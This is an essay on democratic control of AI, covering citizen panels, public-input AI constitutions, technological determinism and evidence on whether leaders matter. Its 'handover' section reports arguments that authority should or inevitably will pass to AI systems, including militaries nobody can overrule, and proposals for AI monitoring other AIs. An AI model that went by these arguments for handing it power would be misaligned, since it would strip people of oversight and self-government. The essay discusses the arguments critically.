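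She wrote that polycentric systems "are not a panacea". Strict rules in one place can push factories to another. Under one international scheme, firms could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from the refrigerants they made, and some seem to have produced the gas to collect the credits. She also called free riding "a major problem".

Frontier AI meets some of Ostrom's conditions. The developers are few and can talk to each other, and METR has begun to look inside one of them. But most people affected by AI have no part in making the developers' rules. Cutting emissions can lower a household's heating bill, but a developer that holds back gets little comparable benefit. It can also move training to another country, as a manufacturer can move a factory. Polycentric governance also relies on trial and error. Fishers can usually change a bad rule the next season,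 but a bad enough mistake with a dangerous technology might leave no chance to correct it.

### The case for guardians

If mistakes can do so much harm, it may seem safer to leave decisions to the people who understand the technology best. This is an argument for guardianship, which means rule by a small group because it supposedly knows better than the public what is good for the public. Plato gave the classic defence of guardianship, and Dahl saw the same idea in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the party.

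Dahl tested guardianship on nuclear weapons because he thought no other subject suited guardianship better. Few decisions were as complex, and none could harm so many people so badly. The best argument for guardianship was that the scientists, officers and strategists in charge already had enough knowledge and public spirit, or that a country could find and train people who did. Dahl refused to dismiss the idea just because brutal regimes had used it as an excuse, since democratic ideas would also fail such a harsh test.

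Dahl's main reply was that knowing how the weapons work does not settle the moral questions about them, such as whether a country may threaten a war that it would be monstrous to fight, whether it should destroy the enemy's cities after losing its own, and when surrender is better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think that specialists were better at such questions than anyone else, and suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

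Better forecasts would help less than one might think. Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies for avoiding nuclear war. The first has a good chance of preventing war, but if war came it would kill almost everyone in the United States. The second makes war much more likely but would limit deaths to about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war were 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second, expected deaths would be the same, at about a tenth of the population. Nobody knows the real figures, but even an expert who knew them exactly could not say which strategy was right, because that depends on how much worse it is to lose a whole nation than a quarter of one.

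Experts also share ordinary people's inconsistencies. Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which an epidemic threatens 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain programme, but most choose the gamble when researchers describe the same options in different words, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

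The record of the actual guardians didn't reassure him. The United States had put several warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, which made arms control harder. And no country had found a satisfactory way to choose and train guardians, or to remove bad ones.

These failures don't prove that ordinary citizens would have done better. Dahl's argument about trade-offs is stronger, because it holds even if the experts are excellent at their jobs. But it applies only where people disagree about what matters, so engineers should still decide how to cool a reactor, since everyone wants to prevent a meltdown.

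In a more recent study, *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren concludes that some views of what nuclear strategy requires are easier to reconcile with democracy than others, but that none makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with it. She attributes part of the conflict to features of the weapons themselves. If some technologies are like this, the public's best chance to control them may come before anyone builds them.

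### A thousand citizens

Dahl's alternative to guardians was to help ordinary people become well informed. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), he proposed panels of about 1,000 randomly chosen citizens who would serve for a year. One panel might choose the most pressing issues, and the others would take one issue each, meeting remotely with help from a committee of scholars. Professional associations would appoint the scholars so that the government could not choose them. At the end of the year, the members would rank the options, as a guide to what the whole public would want if it knew as much as they did. The panels could not make law, but officials who disagreed with a panel would have to explain why.

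Researchers have tried smaller versions of this with AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, and in 2023 it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to create one from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on each other's suggestions. The team turned the results into a constitution, trained a model on it and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution did equally well at language and mathematics, and showed less bias on nine social dimensions.

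So a company can let the public write such principles without making the model worse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the result but points out that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The organisers also had considerable discretion, since four of the researchers turned the raw statements into the final text. Voting on short statements also requires much less of people than a year of study.

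*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that a team at Google DeepMind built to support group discussion and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. The system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise the draft they like best, and the system revises it. The study, which had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators.

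Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time, according to a summary in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They found these statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. Both kinds of statement included the minority about equally well. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after simply sharing their opinions. The results held in a citizens' assembly that reflected the country's population.

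A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead, though a machine can serve many more groups than human mediators can. Less division also does not prove better judgement, since a group can agree on a mistake. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation depends on.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior it intends. Most participants agreed with most of the document, and OpenAI changed it on some points where they did not. Public input therefore changed the rules for a widely used product, but OpenAI wrote the questions and decided which objections to accept.

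### Can citizens judge, and who answers for the result?

A common objection to such panels is that citizens lack the technical knowledge to judge AI. Tobin Craig's *Citizen Forums Against Technocracy?* argues that citizen forums on scientific issues hold little promise beyond the local level and may even strengthen rule by experts. This is plausible, because people who know little about a subject depend heavily on whoever briefs them. Dahl admitted the same worry about his scholars and could only suggest choosing them from many independent bodies.

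But citizens can say what risks they would accept for what benefits without knowing how to build a model. Dahl wanted them to be able to judge either the issue itself or the terms on which they could safely leave it to others. The second ability matters more for AI. A panel could reasonably leave the testing of a model to specialists and still insist that the developer not choose them.

Another objection is that when many bodies share a decision, none of them is responsible for it. After an accident, the company could blame the regulator, and the regulator could blame the panel that advised it. This does happen, but concentrating power does not reliably prevent it. The president of the United States has sole authority to order a nuclear attack, and an aide carries a locked case with the coded orders. The official who looked after the case from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's,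 quoted by Dahl, recalled that no president could open it and that none had received more than one memo on its contents before taking office. In 1982 the American centre that watched for incoming missiles still lacked reliable backup electricity because the problem had been overlooked.

The lasting systems Ostrom studied had many participants, but their members knew who could use what and who was checking. Many centres can share decision-making responsibly if rules assign each decision to somebody, which is one reason to combine distributed decisions with binding institutions. This is difficult for AI because no institution has the authority to assign decisions across all the companies and countries involved.

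### Advice without authority

The most serious objection is that companies can ignore the answers they collect. In late November 2026 the newsletter Obsolete called Anthropic's exercise with the 1,000 Americans little more than "market research", because the company alone decides whether and how to use the answers. It added that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether anyone should build it. Amodei had just protested that his essays constantly stressed the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Obsolete replied that a legitimate process would begin with the decision to build, and that he had already made that decision for everyone else.

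In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have a say in Claude's constitution, but said he would not do it yet because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine elected governments overseeing the technology jointly, and called that "the work of years". He also thinks that AI powerful enough to alarm heads of state could arrive in 2027. If he is right about both timelines, the oversight would come too late for the decisions that matter most.

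The objection is right about authority. The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises dealt with design, and participants had no say over the pace of development or whether to build at all. Dahl's panels would also only give advice, but to officials whom voters can remove. A company could promise to publish its reasons for rejecting the public's advice, which would be easy and useful, but the public still could not dismiss its executives.

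The input still has some value. OpenAI did change its document, and any legislature could now use the tested method and give it real powers. The public's choice is also far from certain. Obsolete asserts that people would never vote for a technology designed to replace their labour, which is plausible but untested. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of public consultation on AI, mentions polling in which people were worried about AI but still preferred that the companies developing it regulate it.

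Moving public consultation from companies to governments would not be enough. *Lost in Translation* compares formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concludes that policymakers were not really listening. Officials who struggle to understand AI tend to rely on academics and business leaders, many of whom work for the main AI suppliers or have ties to them.

Scholars of technology have run into this problem for decades. Taylor Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, observed that these scholars had designed many ways for citizens to take part in decisions about technology, with very little practical effect. He partly blamed the widespread belief that technology follows its own course whatever anyone wants. David Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, replied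 that changing people's beliefs would not be enough, because industries such as fossil fuels have the money to block reform. In his view, citizens' movements need powerful allies, such as trade unions, small businesses or rival industries. For AI, that would mean finding organisations that can penalise a developer or government for ignoring what the public has told it.

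## The case that technology sets its own course

The belief Dotson blamed, that technology follows its own course whatever anyone wants, could be true. If it is, neither a brilliant founder nor a panel of a thousand citizens can steer technology. Few scholars defend the crudest form of this belief, but good evidence supports some weaker versions, and people who build AI often cite them to explain why they carry on.

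### What determinists have claimed

The economist Robert Heilbroner clearly stated the strong version of this case in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists, and found two claims in it. The first is that inventions come in a fixed order, which every society developing its technology has to follow. The second is that each technology brings certain social relations with it, because a steam-mill needs a different workforce and different supervision from a hand-mill.

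Heilbroner had three kinds of evidence for the fixed order. Several people often make the same invention at about the same time. Inventors rarely attempt things far beyond existing technology, and nobody in 1700, for example, was trying to get power from the atom. Experts can also often predict roughly what will come next. He explained the order by what a society knows and what it can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but nobody could build an engine that did useful work until ironworkers could cast large cylinders accurately. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit.

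He also qualified the claim heavily, noting that societies decide how much effort goes into invention and that inventors respond to what people will pay for. He concluded that determinism described one period of history, when capitalism had unleashed technical change but the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. On this view, determinism results partly from weak institutions, and stronger ones could presumably reduce it.

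Scholars who argue about determinism often mean different things by it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in work published in 1990 and 1994, separated three meanings:

- On the nomological account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people believe or want.
- On the normative account, technology escapes control because a society has come to judge everything by efficiency or profit and has stopped asking other questions.
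- On the unintended-consequences account, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or chose.

Bimber thought that only the nomological account deserved to be called technological determinism. He rejected the normative account because a society that values efficiency above everything is driven by its values, and the unintended-consequences account because a surprise does not show that events had to happen as they did.

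Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) belongs with the normative account, although critics often treat Winner as a believer in iron laws. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. An organisation that runs a large technical system comes to influence its market and the politicians who regulate it, and it looks for new missions that fit its equipment. Dotson reads Winner as saying that technology drives history because societies leave innovators, businesses and markets to sort good technologies from bad.

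The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a compromise that he called technological momentum. People can easily shape a technological system when it is young, but it influences them more as it acquires factories, trained engineers, investors and customers who depend on it. One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, whose engineers learned to make ammonia at very high pressure before the First World War. Afterwards its managers looked for other uses for the plant and the staff, and moved on to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. Cheap oil caused heavy losses on the petrol, and in December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, accepted a guaranteed price from the new Nazi government. The agreement was not inevitable, but twenty years of investment had made the alternatives expensive.

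Hughes did not think momentum was irresistible. American carmakers, for example, had spent decades building large cars but started building smaller ones after oil prices jumped in the 1970s. His account leaves a problem of timing, which the British scholar David Collingridge later made famous. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change.

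### Inventions that several people made at once

Most of the evidence for a fixed order comes from simultaneous discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that because the supply of natural talent in a large population changes little from one generation to the next, a burst of invention must come from the stock of existing ideas and devices. For example, once a society has boats and steam engines, someone will build a steamboat.

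Robert Merton, another American sociologist, took this further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Merton argued that discoveries with a single discoverer are the ones that need explaining. Many scientists drop a project when they learn that a rival has published, so a discovery that was about to have two discoverers is recorded with only one.

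Merton also gave genius a role. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and Merton pointed out that it took many other scientists to duplicate what Kelvin did alone. On this account, a genius speeds up discovery, since other people would have reached the same results separately and probably later. That contribution is real but much smaller than the one Carlyle had in mind.

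The lists are weaker evidence of inevitability than they look. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed in 1979 that chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that scientists succeed at each possible discovery once on average, independently of each other. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries would have one discoverer and 26 per cent would have two or more. Pairs would be three times as common as triples, and triples four times as common as quadruples. Merton's counts of 179 pairs, 51 triples and 17 quadruples are fairly close to that, although he also found more discoveries with six claimants than chance predicts. The same formula leaves the remaining 37 per cent of possible discoveries with no discoverer, so a long list of multiples is compatible with people missing many discoveries they were ready to make.

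The compilers also had to decide when two discoveries were the same. Louis Daguerre and William Henry Fox Talbot both announced photographic processes in 1839, and photography appears on Ogburn and Thomas's list. Daguerre's process made a single image on a metal plate, which nobody could copy. Talbot's led to paper negatives, from which anyone could print many copies. Counting both as the same invention ignores the difference in design that mattered most to users.

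Timing is a similar problem. The discoveries fell within a single year in only about a fifth of Merton's multiples, and were a decade or more apart in about a third. A ten-year gap hardly matters in the history of civilisation, but it could determine whether safety research is ready before a dangerous technology is.

Most of the entries also cost little, since one person could make them with a laboratory or just a desk. Nuclear fission was easy to duplicate once German chemists had reported it, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. But only the United States, with its vast plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, had built one by 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949 with the help of stolen designs. In expense, training a frontier AI model is closer to building the bomb than to discovering fission. Several people would very likely have had the underlying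 ideas, but we can't infer from that when anyone would have paid for the machines.

### Selection by competition

Older determinists never explained very well how technology could determine what people do. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later founded GovAI, proposed a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). His version of determinism is the hardest to dismiss because it is compatible with people making free choices.

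Dafoe uses the term military–economic adaptationism for the way competition spreads technologies that make groups richer or better at fighting. Each group, such as a state or company, decides for its own reasons whether to adopt such a technology, and religion, taste or a stubborn ruler may settle the matter. Groups that decline it gradually lose customers, people or territory, and some of them copy the adopters to avoid this. After enough time, nearly all the surviving groups use the technology. Somebody who looks only at the result will think that it had to spread, though every decision could have gone the other way.

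The effect can be strong even without conquest. If half of a continent's output comes from states that adopt a technology and grow by 3 per cent a year, and half from states that refuse it and grow by 1 per cent, the refusers will produce about 12 per cent of the total after a century and about 2 per cent after two, even if none of them has changed its policy or become poorer.

Real governments seldom wait that long. Japan's rulers knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War, and after American warships arrived in 1853 they began to buy modern weapons and later to build them. They could have refused, but they could see roughly what they would lose if they did.

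This mechanism favours whatever helps a group win, which may not be good for its members. Early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers around them, but farming fed more people per acre, and the farmers spread. So even if Dafoe's account is entirely correct, it gives no reason to think the technologies that prevail are the ones people should have wanted.

Dafoe limited his claim, mainly by scale. Historians who study a single workshop or design committee see argument, accident and choice, while those who study whole civilisations over centuries see a pattern. The two groups have long disagreed, but Dafoe argues that both can be right about the level they study. The mechanism also requires real competition and a technology that gives a real advantage, so it explains little about details such as the colour of the telephone.

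AI meets some of these conditions much better than others. The competition is fierce, and the military and economic advantages look large. But this kind of selection works over many rounds and many competitors, while AI has about five frontier developers, whose leaders expect the decisive developments within a few years. None of these developers has yet failed because it was too careful. They respond mostly to the expectation of losing. That expectation can be mistaken, or can exaggerate how much a short delay would set them back. Agreements can also change it, though they can't change a competitor's past victories. An agreement that bound all the serious competitors would remove the pressure entirely if they kept it.

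### The bicycle

The best-known attack on determinism came from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, two sociologists who argued in 1984 that engineers and users together construct a technology. In their study of the bicycle, they pointed out that the high-wheeled penny-farthing of the 1870s, which now seems a clumsy step toward the modern machine, worked very well for the athletic young men who rode it, partly because it was dangerous and let them show off. Women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, and older men saw it as a machine that threw people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker concluded that there were in effect two machines, one daring and one unsafe, and that no engineering test could decide which was the real one.

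The low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel appeared in 1879 but didn't become standard until about 1898. The air-filled tyre also had an uncertain start. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which bothered riders of low bicycles far more than it bothered racing cyclists, and many people thought it ugly. Then riders with air tyres began to win races, and the racing cyclists who had laughed at the tyre wanted it for speed. Pinch and Bijker use the term "closure" for the point at which the groups that matter accept one design and the argument stops, though the groups may accept it for different reasons.

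This is good evidence against the idea that only one design was possible, or that the best design wins because it is best by a standard everyone shares, but it is poor evidence against Dafoe. The air tyre prevailed because it won races, which is a very clear case of selection by competition, and by the end of the century people in many countries were riding much the same bicycle. Dafoe treats social construction as one case of a broader process in which something selects among designs. Fashion, law or the concerns of women cyclists can do the selecting, and they have more influence where military and economic competition is weak.

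Winner raised a different objection to this school in 1993, arguing that Pinch and Bijker's method attends to the groups that took part in the argument and overlooks the people who had no voice in it. Most people have no voice in the argument over AI. A handful of companies might debate the design of their models at length, and the result would be entirely socially constructed even though the public had no part in it.

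### Who gains when people call it inevitable

Sociologists had spent decades refuting the nomological account when Dotson suggested that they should have focused on its popular form. Hardly any scholar holds the account, but a great many citizens and officials assume something like it, and the effects of that assumption are what matter politically. He calls it a governing mentality, meaning a pattern of half-conscious assumptions that shapes what people think it is possible to decide. People with this mentality assume that if a technology can exist, it ought to, and that the public's job is to adapt. The people in charge of the technology then escape criticism because its course seems inevitable.

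Dotson's example is American farming. Drawing on work by the historian Shane Hamilton, he describes how the word "agribusiness" helped present large industrial farms in the mid-twentieth century as the natural next stage, although government policy was doing a good deal to create them. Farm policy then moved further towards supporting corporations, which made the prediction look correct. He thinks this is circular because officials who believe they can only adapt to a technology stop trying to direct it, and it then does determine what they do.

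He makes a similar complaint about permissionless innovation, a phrase he traces to Vinton Cerf of Google. Its defenders want to allow new technologies by default and deal with any problems later. They are not determinists, because they don't claim to know where technology is going, but they too ask the public to adapt to decisions that companies have already made. James O'Sullivan applied the criticism to AI in the magazine Noema in December 2025, arguing that talk of inevitability protects the people making the decisions.

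The charge identifies who benefits from the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. An oil company gains if people think demand for oil will last another thirty years, and demand may in fact last that long. Dotson argues directly against the most sweeping version of the belief. If every feasible technology had to appear, no promising technology would have come to nothing, but many have. This doesn't refute Dafoe's version, because Dafoe only expects competition to force the adoption of technologies that confer a large advantage.

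### "If we do not build it, others will"

Determinism usually comes up this way in arguments about AI companies. Anthropic relied on a form of determinism when it dropped its promise to pause. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would probably go on, and the rest would probably go on if any one of the others stopped. That doesn't mean the five companies together, or the governments that can give them orders, have no choice. Even one company stopping might slow the others down, because a company near the front may be the reason they are in a hurry.

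A company that uses the argument usually adds that it is more careful than its rivals, so the world is safer if it stays in. This claim is in tension with determinism, because it assumes that who builds the technology affects the outcome. It may still be right. If, to use invented figures, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent when the careful company leads the field and 15 per cent when a careless one does, staying in looks safer. But if the careful company's departure slowed everyone down enough to cut the 15 per cent risk by more than a third, leaving would be safer. Nobody has measured either number, so people who agree about the logic can still disagree about whether the company should stay.

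One example is the disagreement between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Alexander supports a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. He opposes what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), in which worried companies, and worried employees within them, would stop even if nobody else did. He thinks this could help bring about a pause, but would leave the technology to people who care less about safety if the pause never came. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that staff who resign and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. He says the two of them differ less in practice than it seems. They disagree mostly about how likely a global pause is and how much a careful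 company can achieve without one.

### The handover dispute

In the autumn of 2026 the debate shifted from whether anyone can stop AI to whether people will remain in charge once it exists. On 22 October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard that he later published as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own. He described a hypothetical company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital. If those systems do better without human involvement, the owners have a strong reason to give up control, and competitors who keep human managers fall behind. If this happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce without anyone having decided that they should. This is Dafoe's reasoning applied to competition between companies.

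Dean Ball thinks there is a widespread "silent consensus" in the AI industry that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this belief because they feel the outcome is inevitable, and that not all of them think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company. He told her that he did not prefer a future with a benevolent AI permanently in charge of humanity, but that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and he saw no alternative. One anonymous remark does not establish a consensus, but it is an example of the resignation Ball describes, from someone helping to build the technology.

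Ball argued that people who believe the change is inevitable have been wrong about its speed. Someone who held this view five or ten years ago, and heard what today's systems can do, would probably have expected far more unemployment than there is. This is thin evidence, because Ball was guessing at what such people would have forecast, and a slow change can still happen. He conceded as much, saying that if companies without people start to beat companies with them, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

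Ball's own remedy is less clear. According to the Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, he suggested that developers avoid building the most dangerous kinds of system, that information about AI be restricted to a trusted few, and that the industry perhaps be nationalised. The writer objects that this would hand a monopoly to companies like Ball's own. The objection is fair, but Ball's imagined company also suggests a simpler remedy. A law requiring a person to approve certain decisions would slow every company in the country equally, so none would lose ground to domestic rivals by obeying. The pressure would then come from countries without such a law, a smaller and more familiar problem, though not an easy one.

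A month after the lecture, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), citing anonymous sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. She also cited an old company slide, made public in litigation, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's remark in a February interview that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

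Amodei called the suggestion absurd. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted in another post, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since antiquity that it decides faster and better than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, it would be wrong to give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and this holds "word for word" for government by AI. He said the article confused AI that takes over tasks with AI that governs, which means deciding what everyone should aim for. He often welcomes AI taking over tasks such as designing a drug or driving a car, with reservations about lost jobs and about systems that build their own successors, but he thinks letting AI govern is a terrible idea.

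Mowshowitz thought the denial fit everything else he knew Amodei had said in public, and took the slide as a sign that somebody at the company had once thought differently. He also suspected that OpenAI was behind much of the criticism. Rivals have an interest in making Anthropic look alarming, and their record is mixed too. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* cites a 2017 post in which Altman wrote that humanity could fade away as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or find a way to merge with it.

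The distinction between tasks and government is sound, but Ball's imagined company shows why it may not hold in practice. The owners hand over one task after another to machines, each for a good reason, until they have very little left to decide, without anyone voting to be governed by machines. An executive can sincerely oppose handing control to machines and still run a company that contributes to it.

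Other people argue openly that a handover would be good. Alexander (2026), in *Against Against Handover*, separates his view from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity even at humanity's expense. He wants human interests to come first and thinks trustworthy AI might serve them better than politicians do. He sees government as a provider of services, such as order and coordination, and thinks people should not mind who or what provides them.

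Alexander's most interesting argument is about tyranny. A would-be dictator today needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce his orders, and both may refuse. AI could replace them all. If the new military systems obey the president, the president can stage a coup at any time. If they need the agreement of three officials, those three can stage one together. Alexander would build the systems to be loyal to democracy, so that they refuse unlawful orders as a good soldier would. He accepts that this already makes AI the final guarantor of the state. Later, he imagines an AI running for president, and then a parliament in which each citizen has an AI delegate that votes as the citizen would with more time and better information, and that the citizen can overrule at any time.

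These proposals are very different by the test that Dahl applied to nuclear weapons. A delegate that a citizen can overrule holds delegated authority, but an army that nobody can overrule holds surrendered authority, however democratic its values. If its makers got those values slightly wrong, nobody could take that authority back. In the strongest version of his proposal, as Teslo quotes him, Alexander would let a godlike and fully aligned AI arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough for this, and asks at what point most of humanity would have consented. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants to hand over most high-stakes decisions to systems whose values change as they reflect, once people have tested them well. That seems harder to reconcile with Dahl's test, since people would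 later be governed by values other than the ones they had tested.

All of these writers make the case conditional on AI that reliably has the right goals. Determinists worry that competition will drive a handover before that condition is met. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon as saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that succeeded have been those that gave themselves over to the machine future. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also wants people to stay in control, would use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep them below the level at which they could endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and says that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. He concludes that the AI companies have no real plan for avoiding a handover,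 and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

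## Evidence on whether individual leaders change outcomes

When a leader suddenly disappears, determinists expect the country or company to carry on much as before under almost any successor, because they think outside pressures decide its course. Admirers of great leaders expect the course to change. These predictions are hard to test because leaders, though often replaced, are seldom replaced at random.

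### Why a leader's record proves little

The reasons organisations change leaders also affect what happens next. After two terrible years, a company may replace its chief executive with a reformer. If the terrible years were partly bad luck, profits will probably recover under anybody, and the reformer will get the credit. Elections cause the same problem. In the lecture slides *Leaders*, Olken points out that presidents are more likely to lose when the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of president provides little evidence of either president's effect.

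People also credit leaders with growth that was due to luck. According to *Leader Value Added*, a paper on national leaders and growth, fast growth is part of the case made for the rule of Deng Xiaoping in China, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Paul Kagame in Rwanda. Suppose that a country's growth varies purely by chance from year to year, and that eight leaders rule it for five years each. Some leaders will still have higher average growth than others, and these differences will typically seem to explain about 18 per cent of the variation in growth over the 40 years, even though no leader affected it. Statisticians can correct for this, but real economies also have runs of good and bad years, and a run that falls within one leader's term looks like that leader's work.

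Researchers therefore look for cases in which chance decides when a leader goes.

### National leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by studying deaths in office from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes, whose timing usually has little to do with the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country. That left 57 deaths from illness or accident with enough data to study.

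For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after. A successor may be better or worse than the dead leader, so they tested whether growth changed in either direction by more than it usually did in that country. The variance of the changes, a standard measure of spread, was 31 per cent higher than normal. Averaged across all the deaths, growth hardly changed, as expected if better and worse successors offset each other.

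From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than roughly five out of six leaders, adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Over a decade, the extra growth would make people about 16 per cent richer. The result is more credible because Jones and Olken found nothing unusual when they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, and because growth beforehand did not predict when leaders would die.

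Growth changed sharply in some cases. Income per person in Mozambique shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after his death. But in many of the 57 cases growth did not visibly change.

The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in a leader's quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. It was particularly strong in autocracies without political parties or without a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken take this as support for Max Weber's view that individuals matter most where institutions place few limits on them.

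Leaders of democracies may still have influence. They were a minority of the 57 leaders, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The method also detects a leader's effect only if the successor differs from them. When a colleague from the same party replaces a dead prime minister, growth may stay the same even though a very different person would have changed it. A leader can also change a great deal of policy without measurably changing the growth of the whole economy.

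Chance also affects whether assassination attempts succeed. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, 13 minutes before a bomb went off there. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares the 59 attempts that killed a national leader between 1875 and 2004 with the 239 that failed, assuming that the difference between them was largely luck. A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts.

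Part of that difference could come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives one may tighten his control. Even so, whether the assassination succeeded affected how the country was run. This is hard to reconcile with the view that leaders are only labels for deeper forces. The effect was on the rules of government, which many people would expect to outlast any one ruler.

### Do managers have a style of their own?

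The evidence that individual leaders change outcomes is weaker for companies. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 executives who had held top jobs in at least two large American firms. The executives seemed to take their habits with them. For example, an executive whose first company had borrowed heavily or bought many other firms tended to do the same at the next one.

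However, a board that wants to grow through takeovers will probably hire a manager known for them, so the company's policy changes when the manager arrives even though the board chose it. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by looking at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's performance, such as death or illness. Investment and borrowing changed no more than usual after these departures, but changed more than usual when the board had probably wanted a change. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce also showed that the usual statistical test can find managerial styles in data scrambled to remove them.

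Their results suggest that boards choose a direction and then a person to suit it. The results are also compatible with Jones and Olken's findings on countries. A chief executive who answers to a strong board resembles a democratic leader more than an autocrat, and a board that is satisfied with its strategy will look for a successor who continues it.

In *Leadership or Luck?* (2021), the political scientists Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler offered a more general way to separate leadership from luck. They measure how much of the variation in results seems to follow changes of leader, then shuffle the order of the leaders' terms thousands of times, keeping the length of each term, and measure it again. In a country with eight leaders and random growth, the shuffled terms would explain about as much of the variation as the real ones, so they would correctly conclude that the leaders had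 no effect. When they applied the method to politics, business and sport, the importance of leaders varied a good deal between settings. Some leaders do matter by this test, but a good record alone is not enough to show that a leader did.

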